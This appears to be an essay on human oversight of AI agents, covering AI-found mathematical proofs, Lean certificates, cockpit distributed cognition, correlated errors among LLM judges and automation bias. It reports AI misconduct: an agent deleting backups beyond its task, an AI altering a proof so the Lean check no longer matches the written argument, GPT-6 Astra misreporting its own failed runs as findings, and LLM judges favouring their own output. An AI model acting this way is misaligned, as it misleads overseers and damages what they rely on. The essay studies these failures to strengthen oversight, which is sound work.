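Toon's rough criteria for understanding depend on differences in speed and convenience that AI has since removed. Tom can now ask a language model about Dutch roll and read out a fluent, correct answer within seconds. If Barbara asks him about swept-back wings, he can ask the model that too. The information is easy to access, he may accept it automatically, and he doesn't hesitate. By Toon's criteria he comes close to understanding Dutch roll, though he has only passed questions to the model and read out its answers.

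Barbara still differs from Tom in that she connects the principles to the plane herself. She keeps her intermediate results on paper, but she works out every step, including which terms in the equations are small enough to ignore and which way each arrow should point. If she draws an arrow the wrong way, the next sketch may look odd to her, and she can trace the mistake. The model does these steps for Tom and gives him the conclusion. If it told him that the plane would roll to the right, nothing he knows would conflict with that.

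Together, Tom and the model can answer questions about new cases, so a defender of extended understanding could say that they understand Dutch roll together. Perhaps they do, but almost all of that understanding comes from the model. An overseer's job is to catch the model's errors, and for that purpose the model has replaced Tom.

The same model could extend Barbara. She might predict how the angle of the wings changes over time, ask the model to plot it, and then look into any difference between the two curves. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, used AI in a similar way after the AI company OpenAI released hundreds of AI-found proofs in October 2026. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages quoted by her husband, Aaronson,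 in *Shtetl-Optimized*, his blog on theoretical computer science, she said the paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for reasonable versions of two claims about one component of the proof, and it put them together from statements scattered throughout the paper.

Moshkovitz knew which claims such a component has to satisfy, so she could decide what to ask for and judge the answer. She also noticed that many citations were irrelevant and suspected that a proof built on a more natural construction might exist. A reader without her background could have typed the same question but would have been much less likely to spot a bad answer.

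### Two proofs from November 2026

In November 2026, people working with AI announced proofs of two famous conjectures. Computers have checked both proofs, but people understand one of them much better than the other.

The first is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials that take a string of inputs, each 0 or 1, and give a value between 0 and 1. If a polynomial *p* has degree *d* and variance Var(*p*), the conjecture says that at least one input has an influence of at least

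poly(Var(*p*)/*d*),

which means, roughly, some fixed power of that ratio. Influence measures how much the value tends to change when someone flips the input. So if a polynomial is fairly simple and its value varies noticeably, it can't depend so thinly on all its inputs that no single one matters. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains what follows for quantum computers. On most inputs, they can't answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

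David Turturean discovered the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford then studied it and wrote a guide for other experts, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The guide organises the argument into four main steps, relates each to earlier mathematics, and compares average-case and worst-case versions of a central inequality. It uses weaker exponents than the original proof to make the key ideas clearer.

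This is good evidence of the abilities that Grimm and Hills describe. A reader who knew only that the proof was valid couldn't say which parts can be relaxed while keeping it valid. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models, but by Toon's argument this doesn't count against their understanding, as long as they could make the connections themselves. The proof also has a Lean certificate, a version that Lean has checked from start to finish, and Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

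The second is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining the argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have written in total. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

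Mathematicians openly admit that they understand little of the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes the use of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself said that he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the code was probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

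He was right about the length. Within five days Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* records checks of both versions and links to a guide he is writing in ordinary mathematical language with the help of several AI models. The guide's 22 November draft is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates, and proves the estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can learn from it how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, but not yet why the inequality is true.

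This may change soon, because the Riemann proof is newer and much longer than the other, and many people are working on it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear about it. Months earlier, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao urged his colleagues to care less about who proves a result first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a proof and finding the right version of it.

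### When a certificate is enough

For someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the certificate is enough. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports four findings. The statement is correct, because it comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people have compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools have confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checking programs, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, have accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

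People had to read and judge the statement, but not the proof. This works only if the statement is right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such certificates, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is never equal to *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

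Lean would reject any proof of this false statement, so someone would probably notice the slip. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone had added the condition that *a* is greater than *c*. The statement would then be trivially true, because *a*ⁿ alone is greater than *c*ⁿ. Lean would certify it, and a careless reader might think that Fermat's Last Theorem had a one-line proof.

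Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The Xena post mentions an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the most irregular groups. Sometimes the certified statement isn't the paper's main theorem, as with about 38 of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code might easily have assumed it did.

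A written explanation can also differ from what the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines cases where AI translates a proof from ordinary language into Lean. The AI succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can alter the argument. The paper shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be sound in such a case, but a person who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that no computer has checked. Overseers face this risk whenever an AI system supplies both a result and a readable account of how it got there.

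The agent that tidied the customer records shows what can go wrong outside mathematics. A program might correctly prove that every customer in the old database still appears in the new one, even though the backups are gone, because the statement it proved didn't mention backups. Overseers can rely on a certificate if people have vetted the statement, independent programs have checked the proof, and the overseer's decisions don't depend on knowing why the statement is true. These conditions can be met when someone uses a theorem in further work, but usually not when an overseer lets an agent run for another month, because the overseer has to anticipate what the agent will do in situations that no one has written down.

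De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a certificate is not enough even in mathematics, and that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can in principle check it alone, without taking anyone's word. Anyone may rerun the checks on the Riemann proof using scripts that Rubinstein has published, but this takes powerful equipment. The Xena post reports that its author's computer ran out of memory when he examined a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at Anthropic's request, and that the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Someone who reruns the check successfully still learns only that the theorem is true.

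That Fermat proof shows how separate the two achievements are. Mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem for decades, so the certificate made them surer of something they already knew. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

People can also follow a bad argument and find it convincing. An attempted proof of Aaronson's conjecture, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to be fallacious. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. It is therefore best for people to understand a proof and for software to check it, as with the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Anthropic did both for an earlier result of Claude's that came out of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Two of its mathematicians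 examined the work to understand it, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude.

### Feeling that one understands

Overseers are poor judges of whether they understand something. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for plain facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people can tell at once whether they know a capital.

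Easy access to information can have a similar effect. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) cites experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overestimate how much they knew without it. Adhikari suggests that chatbots may make this worse, since they turn information into fluent prose that resembles the user's own reasoning, and readers may mistake the clarity of the answer for their own understanding. Adhikari has not tested this. The paper also cites research in which people reasoning with AI help performed better but overestimated how well they had done. An overseer in that position would get good results while overestimating their own contribution.

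Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply the idea to whole fields. They argue that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. These scientists may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or treat a tool as having no point of view when it reflects its makers and its data. Messeri and Crockett argue from earlier research rather than from an experiment, but their argument fits overseers well. Someone who checks an agent only by asking an assistant questions may feel they have covered everything when they have covered only what the assistant is good at answering.

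### Testing an overseer's understanding

Rozenblit and Keil's experiment suggests an easy first test, in which an examiner picks one of the agent's merges and asks the overseer why the agent made it. The overseer should answer in their own words, without looking at the assistant's explanation. They should be allowed to keep the raw log and a notepad, since Barbara would fail without hers. However, a person with a good memory can pass this test by repeating an explanation they read that morning.

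What-if questions are harder to answer from memory. Suppose again that the agent merges any two records with the same name and address. What would it do if the two J. Novaks had different dates of birth? It would still merge them, because it ignores dates of birth. What if one customer had moved house between purchases? It would leave two records for the same person. The best questions are ones that someone with only a vague idea of the agent's method, such as "it finds duplicates", would get wrong.

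The examiner can also ask the overseer to predict failures. Imagine 20 new pairs of records, of which the agent will handle five wrongly. The overseer sees the pairs before the agent runs and picks the five that look most likely to go wrong. Someone who chose at random would get

5 × 5/20 = 1.25

right on average, and would have only about one chance in 200 of getting four or more. So an overseer who finds four almost certainly knows something about where the agent fails. Repeating the test with the assistant available would show how much of that knowledge depends on the tool.

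An overseer can score well on predictions without knowing why the agent fails. People can learn warning signs through long experience, as Temp2 did with her thermometer, and those signs may mislead them after an update. This is a reason to combine prediction with what-if questions. But prediction has the practical advantage that examiners can check the answers against the agent's behaviour without understanding the agent themselves.

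Judging explanations requires an examiner who can tell good ones from bad ones. Blanc and colleagues could write and grade an exam on the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. An examiner could use Rubinstein's draft to ask how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality, but the draft provides no way to grade an answer about why the inequality holds.

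## Oversight as the work of people and tools together

An exam can test one overseer, but several people and programs often share the work of oversight. At the company whose agent deleted the backups, one person might know how the agent matches records, another might run the storage system, and a third might read the assistant's summary each morning. Whether anyone notices the missing folder depends partly on what each person sees and tells the others.

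In the distributed cognition approach, researchers study a working group and its instruments as a single system. They ask how the system represents information and how that information changes as it moves around, which are questions psychologists usually ask about one person. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, say that thinking can be spread across the members of a group, between people's minds and the objects around them, and over time, when earlier work changes what people have to do later.

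A queue is a simple example. *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) points out that people standing in line keep a public record of their order of arrival. Nobody has to memorise the order, because anyone can see it.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies this approach to the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized passenger jet, as they prepare to land. He drew on an airline's operations manual and on more than 100 flights he observed from cockpits.

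A jet's wings are designed for fast flight. To fly slowly before landing, the crew has to enlarge the wings by extending panels called slats and flaps. If the plane flies too slowly for the panels' current setting, it stalls, meaning the wings suddenly lose lift. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore has to make each change near a particular speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

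About half an hour before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from the fuel gauge and finds the matching card in a booklet. If the gauge shows 121,600 pounds, the pilot uses the 122,000-pound card. It gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and lower speeds for each flap setting, down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees.

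The pilot who isn't flying puts the speed card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides small markers called speed bugs to the key speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. As the plane slows and the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is suitable and moves the lever.

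An orange marker shows the target speed for the final approach. The engineers made its base about ten knots wide so that the marker would be easy to find without hiding more than one large tick on the scale. Pilots themselves discovered that they could also use this width to check their speed, because the plane is within five knots of the target whenever the needle points to any part of the base.

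Hutchins thinks other writers were mistaken to call speed bugs a memory aid for pilots, because the bugs do nothing to improve a pilot's memory. They let the pilot check whether the needle is close to a marker instead of remembering a number, reading the scale and comparing the two. Hutchins thinks the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds.

The same speeds now exist in several places, so the crew can compare them and catch various mistakes:

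| What the crew compares | Mistake this can reveal |
|---|---|
| The weight on the card and the weight on the gauge | The pilot chose the wrong card |
| The speeds one pilot reads out and the speeds the other repeats | A pilot misread or misheard a number |
| The markers on both dials and the speeds on the card | A pilot put a marker in the wrong place |
| The slat indicator and the setting the pilot called for | The slats did not extend |
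| The needle and the orange marker | The plane is too fast or too slow |

These comparisons can't catch a mistake that affects every copy. If the gauge showed the wrong weight, the crew would choose the wrong card, and the card, the spoken numbers and both dials would agree. The crew's best protection would then be their experience, because Hutchins notes that pilots also compare the speeds with what they expect for a plane of that weight. He doesn't measure how many mistakes crews catch. Some comparisons are compulsory, but he thinks the number of additional checks may depend on how much time pilots have and whether they feel things are going well.

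In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report for NASA, Hutchins writes that to detect an error, someone has to compare representations of the same thing that came from different sources or processes. In the late 1980s, an airline tried to stop its crews from flying at the wrong altitude by requiring the pilot who set the target altitude to announce it and point at the display until the other pilot read the number aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the opportunities to detect an error from four to eight, though he doesn't report how many errors it prevented.

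### From one mind to a whole system

Hutchins sees a large overlap between distributed cognition and Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis, but also two differences. First, the extended mind thesis describes one kind of thinking, while distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking, including the cooperation of different areas within one brain. Second, evidence has to settle whether a mind extends into the world in a given case, but no experiment could refute distributed cognition, because the perspective itself makes no factual claim.

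The extended mind thesis also assumes a centre, the person or brain from which thinking extends. Distributed cognition allows a system to have one centre, several or none, depending on where information flows most densely.

Distributed cognition avoids a problem that the extended mind thesis has with oversight. On Clark and Chalmers's account, an assistant is a weaker candidate for being part of the overseer's mind if the overseer double-checks its summaries. In distributed cognition, a check is another flow of information, and the assistant belongs to the system whether or not anyone trusts it. But a team that approves every summary unread is also a distributed cognitive system, so someone still has to measure what a team catches to know whether its oversight is any good.

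The cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished two views of a tool. In the system view, the tool improves performance because the person and the tool together can do more than the person alone. In the personal view, the person is no more capable than before but has a different task. A shopper with a list, for example, has to write the list, remember to take it and read it in the shop, even though it looks as if the shopper's memory has improved.

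Both views apply to the assistant that summarises the agent's log. In the system view, the company can now review 6,000 lines in a minute. In the personal view, the overseer's task has changed from finding mistakes in a log to deciding whether to believe a one-paragraph summary. Speed bugs also change the pilots' task, but the new task is easier and still involves watching the plane's speed. The overseer's new task may be harder than reading the log, because the summary gives little evidence of its own accuracy.

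### Overseeing well when nobody understands everything

A system can solve a problem that no part of it solves alone. Suppose air traffic control tells a crew to be at a certain altitude by a certain point on the route. In an older plane, a pilot works out how many minutes remain and divides the height to be lost by that number to get the rate of descent. Newer Boeing planes have a moving map with a green arc that shows where the plane will reach the altitude the pilot has selected. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls between the plane and that point. Hutchins observes that the computer has no record linking the altitude to the point, and the pilot does no arithmetic.

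A team can oversee an agent in the same way. One colleague could check a sample of the merged records. Another could run a simple program each morning to compare the list of folders with the previous evening's. Neither would need to understand the whole night's work, though a lone overseer might. Together they could find the bad merges and the missing backups. It may be hard to say who is responsible when such a team fails, but the team can still be good at catching errors.

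For people and tools to work together, the system's intermediate states have to be visible. Hutchins found that modern autopilots often don't display theirs. A display might show that the autopilot is in VNAV SPD mode, but the pilot has to consult two pages of the flight computer to find its target speeds and altitudes. Captains also complained that they couldn't easily see what the first officer was entering into the computer.

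An accurate new display can still hide useful information. Many newer cockpits replaced the round airspeed dial with a moving strip of numbers. A needle's position shows at a glance whether a plane is flying fast or slowly, but the strip looks much the same at any speed. Hutchins says that investigators have linked at least one fatal accident to a crew losing track of its speed while using such a display. A company that replaces logs with summaries could lose similar cues, because someone scrolling through a log may notice that it is unusually long or full of deletions without reading it closely.

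Someone on the team also needs the job of making the comparisons and the time to do it. Airlines write cross-checks into their procedures, and crews set their speed bugs before the busiest part of the flight. An overseer could likewise list the agent's off-limits folders before it starts work, when there is time to think, and the morning check would then take seconds.

### How much a second checker adds

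Even a team that does all this gains little if its checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers look for the same errors, and an alarm from either is enough for the team to act. One misses a proportion *p* of the errors, and the other misses *q*. The chance that both miss an error is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together.

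The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the standard deviations of the scores are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). The covariance is the chance that both miss, minus *pq*, and it equals *r* times the product of the two standard deviations.

If each checker misses 20% of errors, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.16*r* as the share that both miss. Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20. The second catches 16 of those if *r* is 0, leaving 4 that both miss. It catches 8 if *r* is 0.5, leaving 12, and none if *r* is 1, leaving all 20.

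A much weaker second checker can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if its misses are independent of the first checker's. If it misses half of all errors but *r* is 0, both checkers miss 10 in 100 errors (0.2 × 0.5). That is fewer than with a second checker who misses 20% of errors with a correlation of 0.5. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which a weak checker may raise more often.

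A small correlation (*r*) between two checkers' misses can be misleading when their miss rates are very different. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers missed 86% and the classifier missed 11%. Both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, which gives an *r* of only about 0.09. But with these miss rates, *r* could not have been higher than about 0.14, even if the testers had missed everything the classifier missed. Anyone comparing checkers should therefore report both the correlation and the number of errors both missed.

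### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other language models, so it matters whether their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity for this purpose. They started from an existing score that uses the proportion of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match in this way on 82% of questions by chance. The score therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

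(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two models matched on 91% of questions, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, this score equals *r*. Goel and colleagues refined the score to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives each answer.

In the first experiment, nine models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate they really were and how similar they were to each judge.

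All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this could be fair, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

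Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers didn't establish that similarity *causes* judges to give higher marks, because they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

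Later work has found the same problem in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar ratio. Two independent judges with error rates of 8% would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.56 raises this to about 4.8%.

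The number of judges on a panel therefore exaggerates how much evidence it provides. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. For the three judges above, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine judges that was worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this on fewer than one.

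Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of specialised models built to make decisions.

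Hossain and colleagues found low correlations, about 0.07, between the leading models and much smaller ones. On one set of pairs, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the most accurate majority vote on that set came from GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote strong ones that are right. A weak but independent checker is more useful where a single flag is enough to make someone review the decision.

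### Models that judge their own work

The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favour their own work, though we might expect them to favour it most of all if they favour similar models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed almost no bias.

Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem might accept the same wrong answer whether it came from itself or from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. This removed almost all of the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but a clear preference remained for most of the 11 models on a broad multiple-choice test. The distinction matters to someone trying to fix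 the bias, but oversight suffers in both cases because the judge approves a wrong answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge and a panel of outside judges ranked the same answer to a medical question. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote which answer made little difference to this bias, which fell slightly, by about 8%, when the researchers revealed the models' identities.

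The same bias could cause trouble in ordinary office work. If a company uses one model both to do a job and to decide whether a person could improve on it, the model may reject the improvement. People can probably still improve on much of what models produce. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

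An earlier round of these tests shows why a separate reviewer is useful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer built on the same model might well accept that explanation.

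### How an overseer becomes a correlated checker

People don't share a language model's training, so a human overseer ought to be a fairly independent check on the model, unless the overseer relies on the model's judgement.

Suppose the overseer and the assistant each miss 20% of errors and fail independently, so that both miss 4 in 100. The overseer then starts to accept the assistant's verdict in a proportion *d* of cases, chosen at random, and judges the rest alone. The overseer still misses 20%, because the assistant is equally accurate. But the chance that both miss an error is now

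0.2*d* + 0.04(1 − *d*) = 0.04 + 0.16*d*.

This is the earlier formula with *d* in place of *r*. If the overseer defers half the time, the correlation is 0.5, and the overseer and the tool now both miss the same 12 of every 100 errors. A manager who looked only at the overseer's accuracy would see no change.

If the assistant is better than the overseer, the manager would even see the overseer miss fewer errors. Suppose the assistant misses 10% of errors and the overseer alone misses 30%. If they work independently, 3% of errors get past both. If the overseer defers to the assistant half the time, the overseer's own miss rate falls from 30% to 20%, but the share of errors that get past both rises from 3% to 6.5%.

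An overseer can lose independence without deliberately deferring to the assistant. Someone who reads the assistant's summary first may check only what it mentions. If it mentions only merges, the overseer may confirm that every merge is correct and never look for a deleted folder. A second overseer who reads the same summary may add little, just as a second pilot can't correct the speeds if both pilots calculate them from the same wrong weight.

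## How overseers use machine advice

An overseer who defers to a tool in half of all cases loses much of their value as a second check. People usually drift into this between seeing a piece of advice and acting on it, rather than deciding to do it.

Suppose the company, having lost its backups, now makes the agent ask permission before it deletes anything. An assistant displays a verdict beside each request. The agent asks to delete a folder called archive_2, and the verdict reads "Safe: duplicate files", but the folder holds the only copies of last month's invoices. The overseer could discover this with one click, by opening a list of the folder's contents.

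### From display to decision

The overseer reads the verdict first, so it can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for people who saw it stop at 65, even though the number was plainly irrelevant. An overseer has a much better reason to start from an assistant's verdict, which is usually right, and may not adjust much from it.

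The list of files is evidence against the verdict. An overseer who approves the deletion despite the list, or without opening it, makes an error of commission, which means following the machine's advice despite other available evidence. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. This could happen if the assistant displayed only warnings and the overseer assumed the folder was safe to delete because none appeared beside the request.

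Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Their participants did a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its recommendations even when the instruments and their training contradicted them. Participants who had only the instruments did better at monitoring.

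How closely people watch an aid also depends on its record. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated plane while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Psychologists call this drop in attention complacency, and it is hard to unlearn when failures are rare. If one request in 500 is dangerous, an overseer has a 61% chance of handling 250 requests without seeing a dangerous one (0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can therefore be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

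Someone who only watches can also lose situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what a system is doing, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, an early AI program that followed written rules. When the expert system failed, people who had relied heavily on it took longer to make decisions by themselves, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control over the task. They thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it.

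Programmers who use AI agents describe a similar problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. The overseer of archive_2 has the same problem if they have approved the agent's requests for months without following how it organises files. They may open the list, see the invoices, and still not know whether copies exist elsewhere.

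The assistant extends the overseer's judgement as long as the overseer opens the list, forms a view and compares it with the assistant's verdict. Overseers often compromise by opening the list only when the assistant reports a risk. This saves time, but the assistant then replaces the overseer for every request it marks "safe", because no human judges those requests.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how readily people take answers from a chatbot. They call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the result.

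The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles. A group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, and briefly justify each answer.

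| | Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot | Answers followed after consulting | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

A simple model accounts for the last column almost exactly. Assume that people who left the chatbot alone did as well as people who had none, and that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. When the chatbot was wrong, the expected share of correct answers is

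(0.472 × 0.458) + (0.528 × 0.202) ≈ 0.32.

When it was right, the same reasoning gives

(0.456 × 0.458) + (0.544 × 0.927) ≈ 0.71.

So once people opened the chatbot, they mostly took on its accuracy in place of their own.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have said 10 cents unaided also counts as having followed the chatbot. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also can't tell from the answers how much thinking participants did. A participant might have accepted a wrong answer after reading the chatbot's justification carefully and finding it convincing, which would not be surrender.

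The effect on confidence is more worrying for oversight. People with access to the chatbot averaged 77% confidence in their answers, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. People were more likely to follow a wrong answer if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

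One further experiment added time pressure, and another paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback after each puzzle. Both changes affected how well people did, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. Today's models rarely fail such puzzles, and few products are wrong half the time, so these rates don't predict how often an overseer will approve a bad action. But the puzzles were unusually easy to check, and many people apparently didn't add 10 cents to $1.10, which would have given them $1.20 and shown that the answer was wrong.

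Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a better system can be rational. Someone who wants the price of a ball should probably ask the model. An overseer is in a different position because the company already has the model's answer and is paying for a second opinion.

### When a person and an AI do better together

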